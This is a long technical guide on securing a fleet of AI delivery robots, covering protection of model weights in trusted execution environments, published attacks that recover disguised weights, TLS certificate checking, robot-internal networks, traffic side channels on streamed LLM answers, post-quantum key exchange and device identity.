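For ResNet18 on a test with 100 kinds of object, the stolen copy reached 15% accuracy against a full TEE, 70% to 79% against the five designs, and 82% with no protection. Relative to the full-TEE result, these accuracies are much higher than those for ArrowMatch, mainly because the answer-only copies in this study were so poor. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of figures which attack is stronger.

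The last column of the table shows that the first four designs become safe only when the TEE performs nearly all the computation, which defeats the purpose of splitting the model. The required share also varied so much between models and datasets that a vendor couldn't predict it without running the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the order of work. A vendor who fine-tunes first and splits afterwards has already spread private information through every layer. Their remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order:

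1. The vendor takes a public model and freezes its weights.
2. It adds small private layers, called slices, that connect the public layers.
3. It trains only the slices on private data.
4. It repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as the accuracy holds.

The trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the slices and the non-linear steps. The GPU runs the public layers, which contain no secrets, on masked inputs. Masking is necessary because an attacker who sees enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could calculate its weights.

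Copies stolen from models protected by TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as copies stolen from models run entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). With TEESlice, the TEE did about 5% of the arithmetic, and the test PC processed 47 to 65 images a second with ResNet18, compared with fewer than 8 when the whole model ran in the TEE. The paper's claim of no accuracy loss holds on average, but on the 100-object test the replacement for ResNet18 scored 76.8%, compared with 79.9% for the original. A robot vendor would want to know which objects account for the difference.

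The same division applies if the fleet adds 30 million private weights to an unchanged public model. At 4 bits each, the private weights take 15 MB, so they fit in 128 MB of secure memory with room for masks and intermediate values.

Moving data between the TEE and the GPU may still be too slow. Many vendors fine-tune with LoRA adapters, small added matrices that resemble the slices. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping all the adapters in the TEE causes excessive communication delays. The paper's system protects only the adapters most useful to a thief and leaves the others on the GPU. This saves time but again exposes some privately trained weights, so a vendor should test its own version against attacks before relying on it.

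### ArrowCloak and the shared direction

Retraining a finished model is expensive, and some vendors would prefer a better disguise. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues proposed one called ArrowCloak, which also changes the direction of each column. The TEE mixes the private columns into a secret vector *v* and adds a different multiple of it to each column:

*w*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers. The TEE then shuffles the columns as before. It needs only one extra product, *Xv*, to correct the GPU's answer, and this takes little computation because *v* is a single column.

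The ArrowMatch attack did badly against ArrowCloak, producing model copies that were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as copies trained on answers alone. On a PC with SGX, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE. GPU calculations took 16% of ArrowCloak's running time, while correcting the answers in the TEE took 41%.

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem behind much of modern lattice cryptography. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) rejected that argument and broke the scheme. To support such a claim, a designer has to show that anyone who can break the disguise could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten their own equation in a similar form, which doesn't prove this.

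The attack, ArrowRevelio, uses the fact that every column contains a multiple of the same *v*:

1. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction that the disguised columns share most strongly. This is almost exactly the direction of *v*.
2. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised columns and the public ones.
3. The attacker matches what is left by cosine similarity, using each column once.
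4. For each pair, the attacker estimates *p*ᵢ and the added multiple of *v*, then reverses both.

The whole attack uses only the weights on the GPU and the public base model, with no queries to the victim model. In the layers Liu and colleagues measured, the estimated direction was always within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

Across six combinations of model and task, the attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the column order. A recovered image classifier scored 90.8%, compared with the original's 92.4%, and gave the same answer as the original 94.4% of the time. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, agreement was 99.5% and 97.9%. A recovered model that outlines polyps in medical images matched its original on 98.4% of the output. Two recovered image generators matched less closely, producing images with the same main subject but different details. The attack on BERT took under 12 seconds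 on a workstation.

An obvious repair is to use many secret directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose columns have 768 entries:

| Secret directions | Answers matching the original | TEE arithmetic, relative to running the protected layers in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

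The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance, and the disguise finally works. But by then the TEE does as much arithmetic correcting the answers as it would running the layers itself. This comparison counts operations, so real timings could differ.

The attack needs the right base model. It matched only 0.09% of the columns when the team used a GPT-2 that others had trained independently, so a vendor that trains from scratch is safe from this method. Keeping the base model's name secret is a weaker defence, because an attacker can try every public model with the same layer sizes and see which one matches.

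ArrowCloak was broken after about a year, so similar designs deserve suspicion until somebody has seriously tried to break them. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that its masking scheme slows inference by a factor of only 1.49, compared with 112 for inference inside the TEE. That scheme also builds its masks from a small number of secret factors. Liu and colleagues exploited this kind of structure, although they didn't attack LoRO.

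### Amulet and VECODI

Crossing between the TEE and the GPU at every layer takes time. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, reports that existing disguises with security guarantees are slow because they involve the TEE so often, while the fast ones are insecure.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this by crossing between the TEE and the GPU only twice per inference. The TEE disguises the whole model once, before use, and stores the result in ordinary memory. For each request, the TEE masks the input, the GPU runs every layer, and the TEE unmasks the final answer.

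For matrix multiplications, Amulet disguises the weights by multiplying them on both sides by secret random matrices. In a simple version, the GPU holds *PWQ* in place of the weight matrix *W*, and the TEE sends the input *X* as *XP*⁻¹. The GPU calculates *XP*⁻¹*PWQ* = *XWQ*, and the next layer's disguised weights begin with *Q*⁻¹ to cancel the *Q*. Unlike scaling and shuffling, this mixes all the columns together. Non-linear steps would give wrong results on the mixed columns, so Amulet first rewrites these steps as larger matrix operations, shuffles those, and then reduces the result to its original size.

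Amulet targets phones and laptops that have a TEE and any ordinary GPU. The attacker controls the operating system, the GPU and the main memory, and can query the model without limit. On models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection, which is 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. If the robot's obstacle model needs 30 milliseconds for an image, Amulet would raise that to between 84 and 144 milliseconds. The robot would travel 13 to 22 cm in that time instead of 4.5 cm.

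Amulet doesn't hide the input or stop an attacker from training a copy on the model's answers. It also assumes that nobody can read the TEE's memory. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights. Since the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak failed, a vendor should wait for outside researchers to attack Amulet using the public base model.

VECODI, from June 2026, is for much smaller devices. Kiri and colleagues built it on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board whose microcontroller has TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for small chips. They point out that the software for running a model is large and may contain bugs, and that if it runs in the Secure World, one bug can also expose the device's keys.

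The system therefore creates a third area between the two worlds. The model and its software stay in ordinary memory, but a small program in the Secure World blocks the rest of the device from reading or changing them. This design reduced the trusted code by 95.64% compared with earlier TEE-based designs and added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

VECODI defends against theft of the model by an attacker who controls all the ordinary software and can read the flash memory directly. The model's provider can also limit how many times a device may run the model, which makes it harder to train a copy on its answers. VECODI also defends against false results passed off as genuine. Each result comes with a signed proof that the right code ran the right model on input from the real sensor, and the person checking the proof doesn't need to see the image. The proof can't show that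 the scene was real, so a photograph held in front of the camera would still pass.

The 0.07% figure implies that one inference took about 1.2 seconds, which is too slow for braking. The delay comes from the slow chip, not the protection. The chip also has only 512 KB of flash memory, and the fleet's obstacle model would need nearly 3,000 times as much. VECODI would suit a small model in one of the robot's sensors.

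### When the attacker owns the memory chips

All these designs assume that the TEE itself is secure. Zhang and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks. Kiri and colleagues leave out those as well as deliberately induced faults and changes to the hardware. These limits are normal for a research paper, but they exclude much of what someone could do with a stolen robot and a workbench.

The weak point is often the main memory, which is usually a separate chip. TrustZone controls which software may read a region of memory, but on many devices it doesn't encrypt that region. The private weights then travel between the memory chip and the processor unencrypted, and a person with the right equipment can record them. Memory chips also keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer when they are cold, so an attacker may be able to move the chips to another machine and read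 the weights there.

Some TEEs encrypt their memory, which stops simple copying but can leave gaps. An attacker can recognise repeated values without the key if the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can also put back an earlier copy of the data if the processor can't detect the change. The first generation of SGX checked for this with a tree of counters, which took up memory and time and helps explain why its protected area was so small. Intel's later server version protects far more memory but dropped the counters.

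The consequences are worse if the attacker extracts both the weights and the key that signs the robot's attestation evidence. The attacker could then use an ordinary computer to pose as a healthy robot and request the key that decrypts each new model.

A vendor should ask the chip maker whether the TEE's external memory is encrypted and whether the chip detects old data being written back to it. If the memory isn't encrypted, the TEE protects the weights from malicious software but probably not from a capable thief. Keys are easier to defend than weights because a 32-byte key can stay inside the processor, while 15 MB of weights usually can't.

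### Choosing between a full TEE, a split and neither

| Arrangement | Where it fits | What the device's holder can still take |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | Models of a few megabytes, or chips whose TEE includes the accelerator | A copy trained on the model's answers |
| Private layers in the TEE, public base on the GPU | Models with a small private part, trained separately | The public base, and a copy trained on answers |
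| Disguised private weights on the GPU | Models whose loss the vendor can tolerate | Possibly all the weights, once someone breaks the disguise |
| No TEE during inference | Public models, or deadlines that the other arrangements miss | All the weights, after taking over the operating system |

A physical attack on the TEE's memory would add the protected weights to the last column of the first two rows.

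The choice depends first on how quickly the model must answer. If the obstacle model has to answer within 100 milliseconds, the vendor should measure its slowest answer on the robot's own hardware, because one late answer can cause a collision even if the average is fast enough. Published timings are a poor guide because most come from desktop PCs. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, and it is half the size of the fleet's model.

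Next, the vendor should test its split by attacking it. An engineer takes everything outside the TEE, adds the public base model, and trains a copy on a limited number of answers. The engineer then trains a second copy on the same answers without the exposed weights. If the first copy is clearly better, the weights outside the TEE leak private information.

The fleet's best candidate is the split that keeps 30 million private weights in the TEE, uses fresh masks and checks the GPU's results. If this split misses the deadline, the vendor should run the model on the GPU without masks and keep the TEE for keys and signature checks, though it would have to drop the one-month secrecy goal for the private weights. Meeting the deadline matters more than secrecy because a late braking decision can injure someone, while a stolen model mainly costs the vendor money, provided the robot has a second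 way to detect obstacles.

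## Protecting traffic between the device and the cloud

A robot that keeps its model safe still has to send pictures, addresses and a credential across networks that its owner doesn't control. TLS protects this traffic only if the robot checks the identity of the server it connects to. Developers can easily leave out that check by mistake, because the robot works just as well without it.

### A TLS 1.3 connection, step by step

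In the current version, TLS 1.3, the robot and the server exchange these messages before the first request:

1. The robot picks a secret number for this connection and calculates a public value from it. It sends the public value, the name of the server it wants and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server picks its own secret number and returns its own public value. Each side combines its secret number with the other side's public value, and both arrive at the same shared secret. They encrypt everything they send from here on.
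3. The server sends its certificate, with a signature over all the messages so far. Only the holder of the certificate's private key can make this signature.
4. The robot checks the certificate and the signature.
5. Each side confirms with a short check value that both saw the same messages, and the robot sends its request.

The shared secret comes from a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In a toy version, each side raises 2 to the power of its secret number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 29. If the robot's secret number is 5, its public value is 3, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 3. If the server's secret number is 11, its public value is 18. Each side then raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret number and divides by 29 again. The robot calculates 18⁵ and the server calculates 3¹¹, and both get a remainder of 15. An eavesdropper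 sees only the public values, 3 and 18. Real connections often use X25519, a method based on an elliptic curve, whose numbers have up to 77 digits.

This works against someone who only listens, but not against someone who can replace messages. Suppose an interceptor picks the secret number 3, which gives the public value 8, and sends 8 to both sides. The interceptor now shares the secret 27 with the robot and the secret 3 with the server, and can decrypt each message, read or change it, and encrypt it again for the other side.

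The certificate check prevents this. The server's signature covers both public values, so the interceptor would need a signature over 3 and 8 from the real server's private key. The robot has to confirm four things:

- A chain of signatures leads from the certificate to an authority the robot trusts.
- The certificate names the server the robot asked for.
- Today's date falls within the certificate's period of validity.
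- The signature over the messages matches the public key in the certificate.

Leaving out any of these checks is dangerous. For example, if the robot doesn't compare names, an interceptor can present a genuine certificate for their own website.

An attacker could get between the robot and the server by setting up a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, taking over a router or giving false answers when the robot looks up the server's address. If the robot skips the certificate check, the attacker can read the street pictures and delivery addresses, copy the API key, and change the cloud model's answer from "wait" to "cross". The robot's own sensors should still make it stop for a car, but the attacker would choose its route. The vendor's signature still protects updates.

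Developers often switch off the certificate check while they work with a test server that has a self-signed certificate, then forget to switch it back on. A flat battery can lead to the same mistake by resetting a robot's clock to 1970. The robot then rejects every certificate as not yet valid, and an engineer under pressure may disable the check. A better fix is for the robot to save the time regularly and never start with a date earlier than the last one it saved.

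### Certificate authorities in a ten-year fleet

The robot needs a list of certificate authorities to trust, and that list has to work for ten years. The vendor can use the public authorities that web browsers trust, run a private authority, or pin the server's key by storing a hash of it on the robot and accepting no other key.

| Method | Who could impersonate the server | How it can break within ten years |
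|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Anyone who deceives or controls one authority on the list | The authority's root certificate expires and the robot never received the new one |
| Private authority | Anyone who steals the vendor's authority key | The root certificate expires, or the vendor loses the key |
| Pinned server key | Anyone who steals that server's key | The server changes its key before the robots learn the new one |

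Browsers trust more than a hundred public root certificates, and by default the authority behind any of them can issue a certificate for any name. The list of trusted roots also changes. When an old root certificate behind Let's Encrypt, a free public authority, expired in September 2021, many older devices that had never received its replacement could no longer connect to websites. Industry rules limit the lifetime of public server certificates. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Renewals won't affect the robots as long as the root stays the same, but the vendor has to automate them.

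A private certificate authority avoids the browser industry's rules and reduces the device's list of trusted roots to one entry. The root certificate should be valid for well over ten years, because a robot may spend a year in a warehouse before its service life begins. But a private authority can't cover the cloud AI provider, because the provider's servers use public certificates.

Pinning leaves an impostor the fewest options, but it can also fail in more ways than the other methods. If the vendor loses the pinned key in a server crash, all 2,000 robots lose their connection at once. If the update server uses the same pin, they also can't download the update that would fix the problem. The vendor can reduce this risk by storing the hash of a spare key on every robot and keeping the spare key offline. Pinning a cloud provider's key is a bad idea because the provider may replace it without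 notice.

For the example fleet, the vendor should run a private certificate authority for its own servers and install two root certificates on each robot, keeping the second root's private key in a safe. To verify the AI provider's servers, each robot needs a short list of trusted public certificate authorities, which the vendor can change through signed updates. The update server should use only certificates from the private authority, so that robots can still receive a new list if the old one fails.

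### Links inside the machine and on its local network

TLS to the cloud doesn't protect the traffic between a robot's own parts. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as networks of networks, in which data flows from sensors through many small programs to the motors. Many robots connect these programs with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source software framework that normally passes messages using DDS (Data Distribution Service). For example, a camera program publishes pictures under a topic name, and other programs subscribe to that topic to receive them.

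DDS needs no central server because programs announce themselves on the local network and find each other automatically. This is convenient for engineers, but it also helps intruders find those programs. By default, ROS 2 doesn't encrypt messages or check who sends them. If the robot's internal network is also connected to its Wi-Fi, a laptop on the Wi-Fi may be able to subscribe to the camera feed or publish a movement command.

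Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Unitree G1 humanoid sends data from its microphones, front camera and laser scanner over unencrypted DDS topics. They note that anyone on the same part of the local network could collect this data just by listening.

ROS 2 has optional security features that give each program a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may use. For each topic, the vendor can choose whether to encrypt messages or only authenticate them, so that the receiver can check who sent them. This choice is useful for camera data, because an uncompressed colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 MB, or 187 MB a second at 30 pictures a second. A vendor short of processing time could authenticate the motor commands and leave the pictures unencrypted on an internal cable.

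The vendor should in any case take the easier measure of keeping DDS off every network that a stranger could join. The robot's main computer should handle all outside connections and forward nothing from them to the internal network.

Motor controllers in cars and many robots use an even simpler link, the CAN bus. Every device on the bus receives every message, and the basic protocol has no way to verify who sent it. The original version carries at most 8 bytes per message. A common protection scheme in cars uses 4 of those bytes, 3 for an authentication code and 1 for a counter that helps detect repeated messages. A random guess at the code succeeds about once in 17 million tries. An intruder sending 1,000 guesses a second would need 4.7 hours on average, so the controller should raise an alarm long before then.

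### What the Unitree G1 sends home

In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined what a G1 robot sends to outside servers. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected over TLS 1.3 to two message brokers, which are cloud servers that pass messages between devices and services by topic. The researchers controlled the robot, so they could read the data without breaking the encryption. They recorded it as the robot's programs handed it over to be encrypted.

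In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 KB every 300 seconds. The reports contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, processor and memory use, and a list of active services. The researchers say the robot did not tell its user about these reports or ask for consent, which they argue breaks European data protection law.

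Two other services, one that streams audio and video and one that handles conversations with the robot, had certificate checks disabled. This left what people say to the robot less protected than its battery readings, which were sent with modern encryption. The study doesn't report intercepting traffic from either service, but anyone positioned between the robot and those servers could presumably have done so.

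The claims about surveillance need more care. The researchers saw software on the robot for recording sound and video and streaming to a cloud service, but write that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm" that this data left the robot. However, the abstract of the full technical report by Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmits. Sabouri's survey also urges caution about such claims.

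The published data rates don't show whether the robot sent only status reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give about 1.03 megabits a second for the connection to the main broker. At that rate the robot would have sent 77 MB in ten minutes, while two or three status reports add up to at most 14 KB. The rate may apply only to a short burst, or the robot may have sent other data that the researchers didn't decode. The difference matters because a steady megabit a second is enough for low-quality video.

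The lead researcher works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper recommends defending humanoids with "Cybersecurity AI", which is also the name of the company's software. The measurements may still be right, but other researchers should repeat them, preferably over a week and on several robots.

An owner who wants to know what a robot sends can start by listing every server it contacts and how much data each one receives. For example, 14 KB in ten minutes is too little data for a video stream.

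### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Someone who records encrypted traffic can still see which server a device contacts, when, and how much data goes each way. TLS 1.3 normally adds a fixed 22 bytes to each block of data, so if the cloud model answers "wait", the block is 26 bytes long, and if it answers "cross now", 31 bytes. An observer who knows the two possible answers can use message size as a side channel to tell them apart without decrypting anything.

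Chat assistants are especially exposed because they stream their answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. If an answer from such a service begins "The path is blocked", an observer sees four packets whose sizes, after subtracting the constant part, are 3, 5, 3 and 8 characters, counting spaces.

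Many sentences fit the token lengths 3, 5, 3, 8, but assistants' predictable phrasing makes some much more likely than others. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described an attack that uses this predictability. They trained one language model to guess the likely first sentence of an answer from its token lengths. A second model guessed the later sentences, using the earlier guesses as context. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. The attacker only had to observe the traffic, and the method worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot.

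Providers responded by hiding token lengths, but timing and overall packet patterns still leak information. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, without trying to recover any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, collected 11,716 unrelated questions, and sent both sets to 28 language models. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carried the answers.

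For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged). The researchers also considered a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, they report that the classifiers found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

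The 100% figure is less certain than it sounds, because a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 3,900, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each real target, an observer could then get two or three false alarms per target. A police force could still use the attack to draw up a short list of suspects, but it would be poor evidence against any of them.

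McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching and fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added filler text of random length to streamed answers.

Padding adds meaningless data to messages to disguise their length. Random padding adds little data, but an observer who sees the same kind of answer many times can average out the randomness. Padding every message to the same length hides the length completely but uses more data. Batching sends several tokens together. If a model produces 50 tokens a second and the service sends them in groups of five, the first words arrive after 0.1 seconds instead of 0.02, and the observer gets a fifth as many measurements. Fake packets use extra data and can delay real ones.

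The delivery robots don't leave the kerb until they have the whole plan, so they can turn streaming off and receive each answer in one piece without delaying their departure. This removes the pattern of individual tokens. The total length would still leak, so the vendor should have every answer padded to, say, 1 KB. Even if all of it were padding, this would add less than 2 GB a day across the fleet's 1.92 million requests.

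Pictures need more padding because a compressed picture of a busy street is larger than one of an empty pavement. If the files range from 60 to 100 KB and average 80 KB, padding them all to 100 KB adds about 38 GB a day for the fleet, or 19 MB per robot. The owner may reasonably decide not to pad them, since anyone close enough to record a robot's radio traffic can usually see the street too.

### Recording now to decrypt later

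An attacker who can't read the traffic today can store it to decrypt later. The recording contains both public values from the start of each connection. A large enough quantum computer could work out a secret number from one of them, derive the same keys as the robot and decrypt everything that followed. CBS News calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

An attacker could easily store the traffic. With pictures of 100 KB, one robot sends 96 MB a day, or 350 GB in ten years, which fits on a cheap disk. The whole fleet of 2,000 robots would produce about 700 TB in that time. Decryption takes more work because every connection has its own secret numbers. If each robot reconnects 20 times a day, the attacker has to break 40,000 key exchanges a day, or 146 million over ten years. An attacker would therefore choose targets carefully, such as robots that deliver to a courthouse. TLS 1.3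 lets a device resume an earlier connection without a new key exchange, which leaves the attacker fewer exchanges to break, so the owner should turn that option off.

The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested a simple test for how urgent the problem is. If data has to stay secret for *x* years, the move to safer encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will have a suitable computer in *z* years, then the owner is already too late when

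*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose customers' addresses must stay secret for ten years and the fleet needs three years to change its encryption. The owner has a problem if a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives before the end of 2039. Nobody knows when one will arrive, and the discoveries that AI companies reported in 2026 make it harder to estimate how long today's methods will last.

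A decrypted API key, however, is useful only if it still works, so recorded keys pose little risk to an owner who replaces them regularly. A recorded model download is also fairly safe, because the vendor encrypted the file with a symmetric key before sending it, and quantum computers threaten 256-bit symmetric encryption much less than public-key cryptography.

The certificate check isn't exposed to this kind of delayed attack, because forging a server's signature in 2040 won't let anyone interfere with a connection that ended in 2027. US federal deadlines reflect the difference. Agencies have until 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems and until 2031 to replace signatures, as Matishak and Martin report. Firmware signature checks in a chip's ROM are the exception.

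### The warnings of December 2026

In guidance issued on 2 December 2026, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum methods and told operators of the US government's most sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods it doesn't approve for those systems. According to Matishak and Martin, websites and software makers use some of these methods widely, but the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened them. For systems that can't move yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. CBS News adds that operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately.

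The NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The joint statement issued the same day said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true, because a weakness may be impractical to exploit this year and still be a good reason to replace equipment that will run until 2036.

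According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, not the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. Many people had assumed it referred to those papers.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and so have always existed. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

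The companies didn't name the affected methods either, so an owner can't tell which parts of a robot's connection are affected, if any. Rumours about particular methods are a poor basis for a security plan. The owner can still act without the details by adopting the US post-quantum standards, which the companies say don't share these weaknesses.

Anthropic's lattice papers describe theoretical attacks on ML-KEM, the post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, as well as on ML-DSA (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026). Anthropic said the results reduce its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses. An owner therefore has some reason to doubt both the old methods and the new one, which is a good argument for using them together.

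### Hybrid post-quantum key exchange

A hybrid key exchange combines a traditional method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. A June 2026 memo to US federal agencies by Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, describes how this works in TLS 1.3. The common version, X25519MLKEM768, changes the start of the connection as follows:

1. The robot generates an X25519 key pair and an ML-KEM key pair, and sends both public keys in its first message.
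2. The server calculates one shared secret with X25519. It creates a second secret with the robot's ML-KEM public key and sends back its own X25519 public value and the encrypted second secret.
3. The robot calculates the first secret and decrypts the second.
4. Both sides join the two secrets together and derive the connection's encryption keys from the result.

ML-KEM hides its secret behind small errors. In simplified form, the robot's private key is a list of small numbers *s*, and its public key consists of a random table of numbers *A* and the result of

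*t* = *As* + *e*

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without *e*, anyone could solve these equations for *s*. All the arithmetic wraps round at 3,329. To send one bit *m*, the server picks its own small random numbers *r*, *e*₁ and *e*₂ and returns

*u* = *A*ᵀ*r* + *e*₁ and *v* = *t*ᵀ*r* + *e*₂ + 1,665*m*

*A*ᵀ is the table *A* with its rows and columns swapped. The robot calculates *v* − *s*ᵀ*u*. The large terms cancel, leaving 1,665*m* plus a small error. The robot reads the bit as 0 if the result is near 0 and as 1 if it is near 1,665. The real method handles 256 bits at once and adds checks against tampering.

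The ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes and the server's reply takes 1,088, so the hybrid adds 2,272 bytes to each new connection. For 2,000 robots that each reconnect 20 times a day, this comes to 91 MB a day, or about 0.05% of the 192 GB of pictures the fleet sends.

The size can still cause one problem, because the robot's first message no longer fits into a single network packet and some old firewalls mishandle one that arrives in two parts. Vought also warns that hybrids add complexity and calls them a resource-intensive stopgap. The warning is fair for a vendor that builds its own encryption, but the fleet's vendor should use one of the common TLS libraries that already include the hybrid.

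The vendor can change the fleet over in five stages:

1. List every connection the robot makes, with the software that encrypts it. The list should include maintenance tools and the mobile modem.
2. Switch on the hybrid at the servers, and let them continue to accept X25519 alone.
3. Update the TLS library on about 20 robots, spread across all the mobile networks the fleet uses, and look for failed connections.
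4. Update the other robots.
5. Configure the servers and robots to refuse any connection without the hybrid.

Until the last stage, a forgotten program can keep using the old method unnoticed. The AI provider's servers must also support the hybrid, and if they don't, the vendor should ask the provider for a date in writing.

A signed configuration file should specify the method, so that the vendor can change it without rebuilding the robot's software. Vought recommends this kind of flexibility because any method may turn out to have a weakness. The robot also needs spare hardware capacity, and the NSA's list of actions, as MeriTalk reports it, includes having enough processing power and memory for future methods.

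The hybrid key exchange protects traffic recorded today from later decryption by a quantum computer, but the server's certificate still has a traditional signature. An attacker who could forge such signatures could impersonate the server from then on. The vendor should plan to replace its private certificate authority's root certificate with a post-quantum one during the fleet's ten-year service life.

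### Testing for interception

An assessor needs a production robot, a test network under their control, and the vendor's list of approved connections. Each program on the robot needs its own test, because one may check certificates properly while another doesn't, as on the G1. The tests should also cover start-up, normal driving, an update and a lost connection, since developers often secure a fallback connection less carefully than the main one.

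| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown authority | Intercepts each connection with a certificate from an authority the robot doesn't know | The robot ends the connection before it sends any credential or data |
| Wrong name | Repeats the test with a valid certificate for a different server | Same |
| Expired certificate | Repeats the test with the right name and an old date | Same |
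| Reset clock | Lets the clock battery run flat and restarts the robot | The robot recovers the time and never skips the check |
| Blocked encryption | Blocks TLS 1.3 and offers older versions or no encryption | The robot behaves as it would in an outage |
| Destinations | Records all traffic for a week | Every server is on the vendor's list, and the data volumes match their stated purpose |
| Local network | Joins the robot's Wi-Fi and looks for DDS topics | The assessor can't see a topic, read a message or publish one |
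| Traffic patterns | Trains a classifier to tell two kinds of answer apart by packet size and timing | It does no better than chance on new recordings |
| Hybrid key exchange | Examines the start of every connection, then offers X25519 alone | Every connection uses the hybrid, and both sides refuse the old method |
| Certificate change | Moves a test server to the spare root certificate | The robot reconnects without a visit from a technician |

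The assessor should run the certificate tests with a test credential, because a robot that fails will send the credential to the interceptor. A robot that closes the connection still fails if it has already sent its API key.

For the traffic test, 1,000 new recordings, half of each kind, are enough for a rough answer. A classifier that guesses at random will usually score between 47% and 53%, so a score of 60% means the traffic still leaks information despite the padding. A score within the guessing range shows only that this classifier couldn't tell the two kinds apart, and a better one may succeed.

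The vendor should repeat the certificate tests automatically before every software release. The tests take minutes, and one changed setting in a release can turn off certificate checking on all 2,000 robots.

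## Identifying each device and limiting what it may do

A robot that checks certificates can verify which server it has reached. The server must also verify which robot is calling (authentication) and decide what that robot may do (authorisation). A server can identify one robot correctly and still wrongly let it steer another. In 2026, researchers disclosed mistakes of this kind at the robot makers SharkNinja, DJI and Unitree.

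### Keys, registration and mutual TLS

Each robot should create its own key pair in the factory, inside a security chip or TEE that never releases the private key. If a factory computer creates the keys and copies them onto the robots, anyone who copies that computer's disk can impersonate any robot in the fleet.

The key also has to be random. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes robot vacuums that connected to their base stations over Wi-Fi. The password came from the vacuum's serial number by a fixed rule, so anyone who knew the serial number could easily work it out.

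Unitree built the same Bluetooth keys into the software of its robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the security researcher Andreas Makris published these keys in July 2025, and that the flaws he and Kevin Finisterre had found were still in Unitree's firmware on 20 September. A hijacked robot could automatically take over others in Bluetooth range. A separate Unitree encryption scheme also used a single 128-bit key for every device, so although the key is too long to guess, anyone who reads it from one robot has it for all of them.

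In a related weakness, attackers can get the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. They could then alter an update and the robots would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products on sale on 26 February 2026.

A thief can't copy a key locked in a chip to a laptop, but a thief who controls the robot's software can still use the chip to sign a login. The vendor therefore needs a way to block a stolen robot even if its key never leaks.

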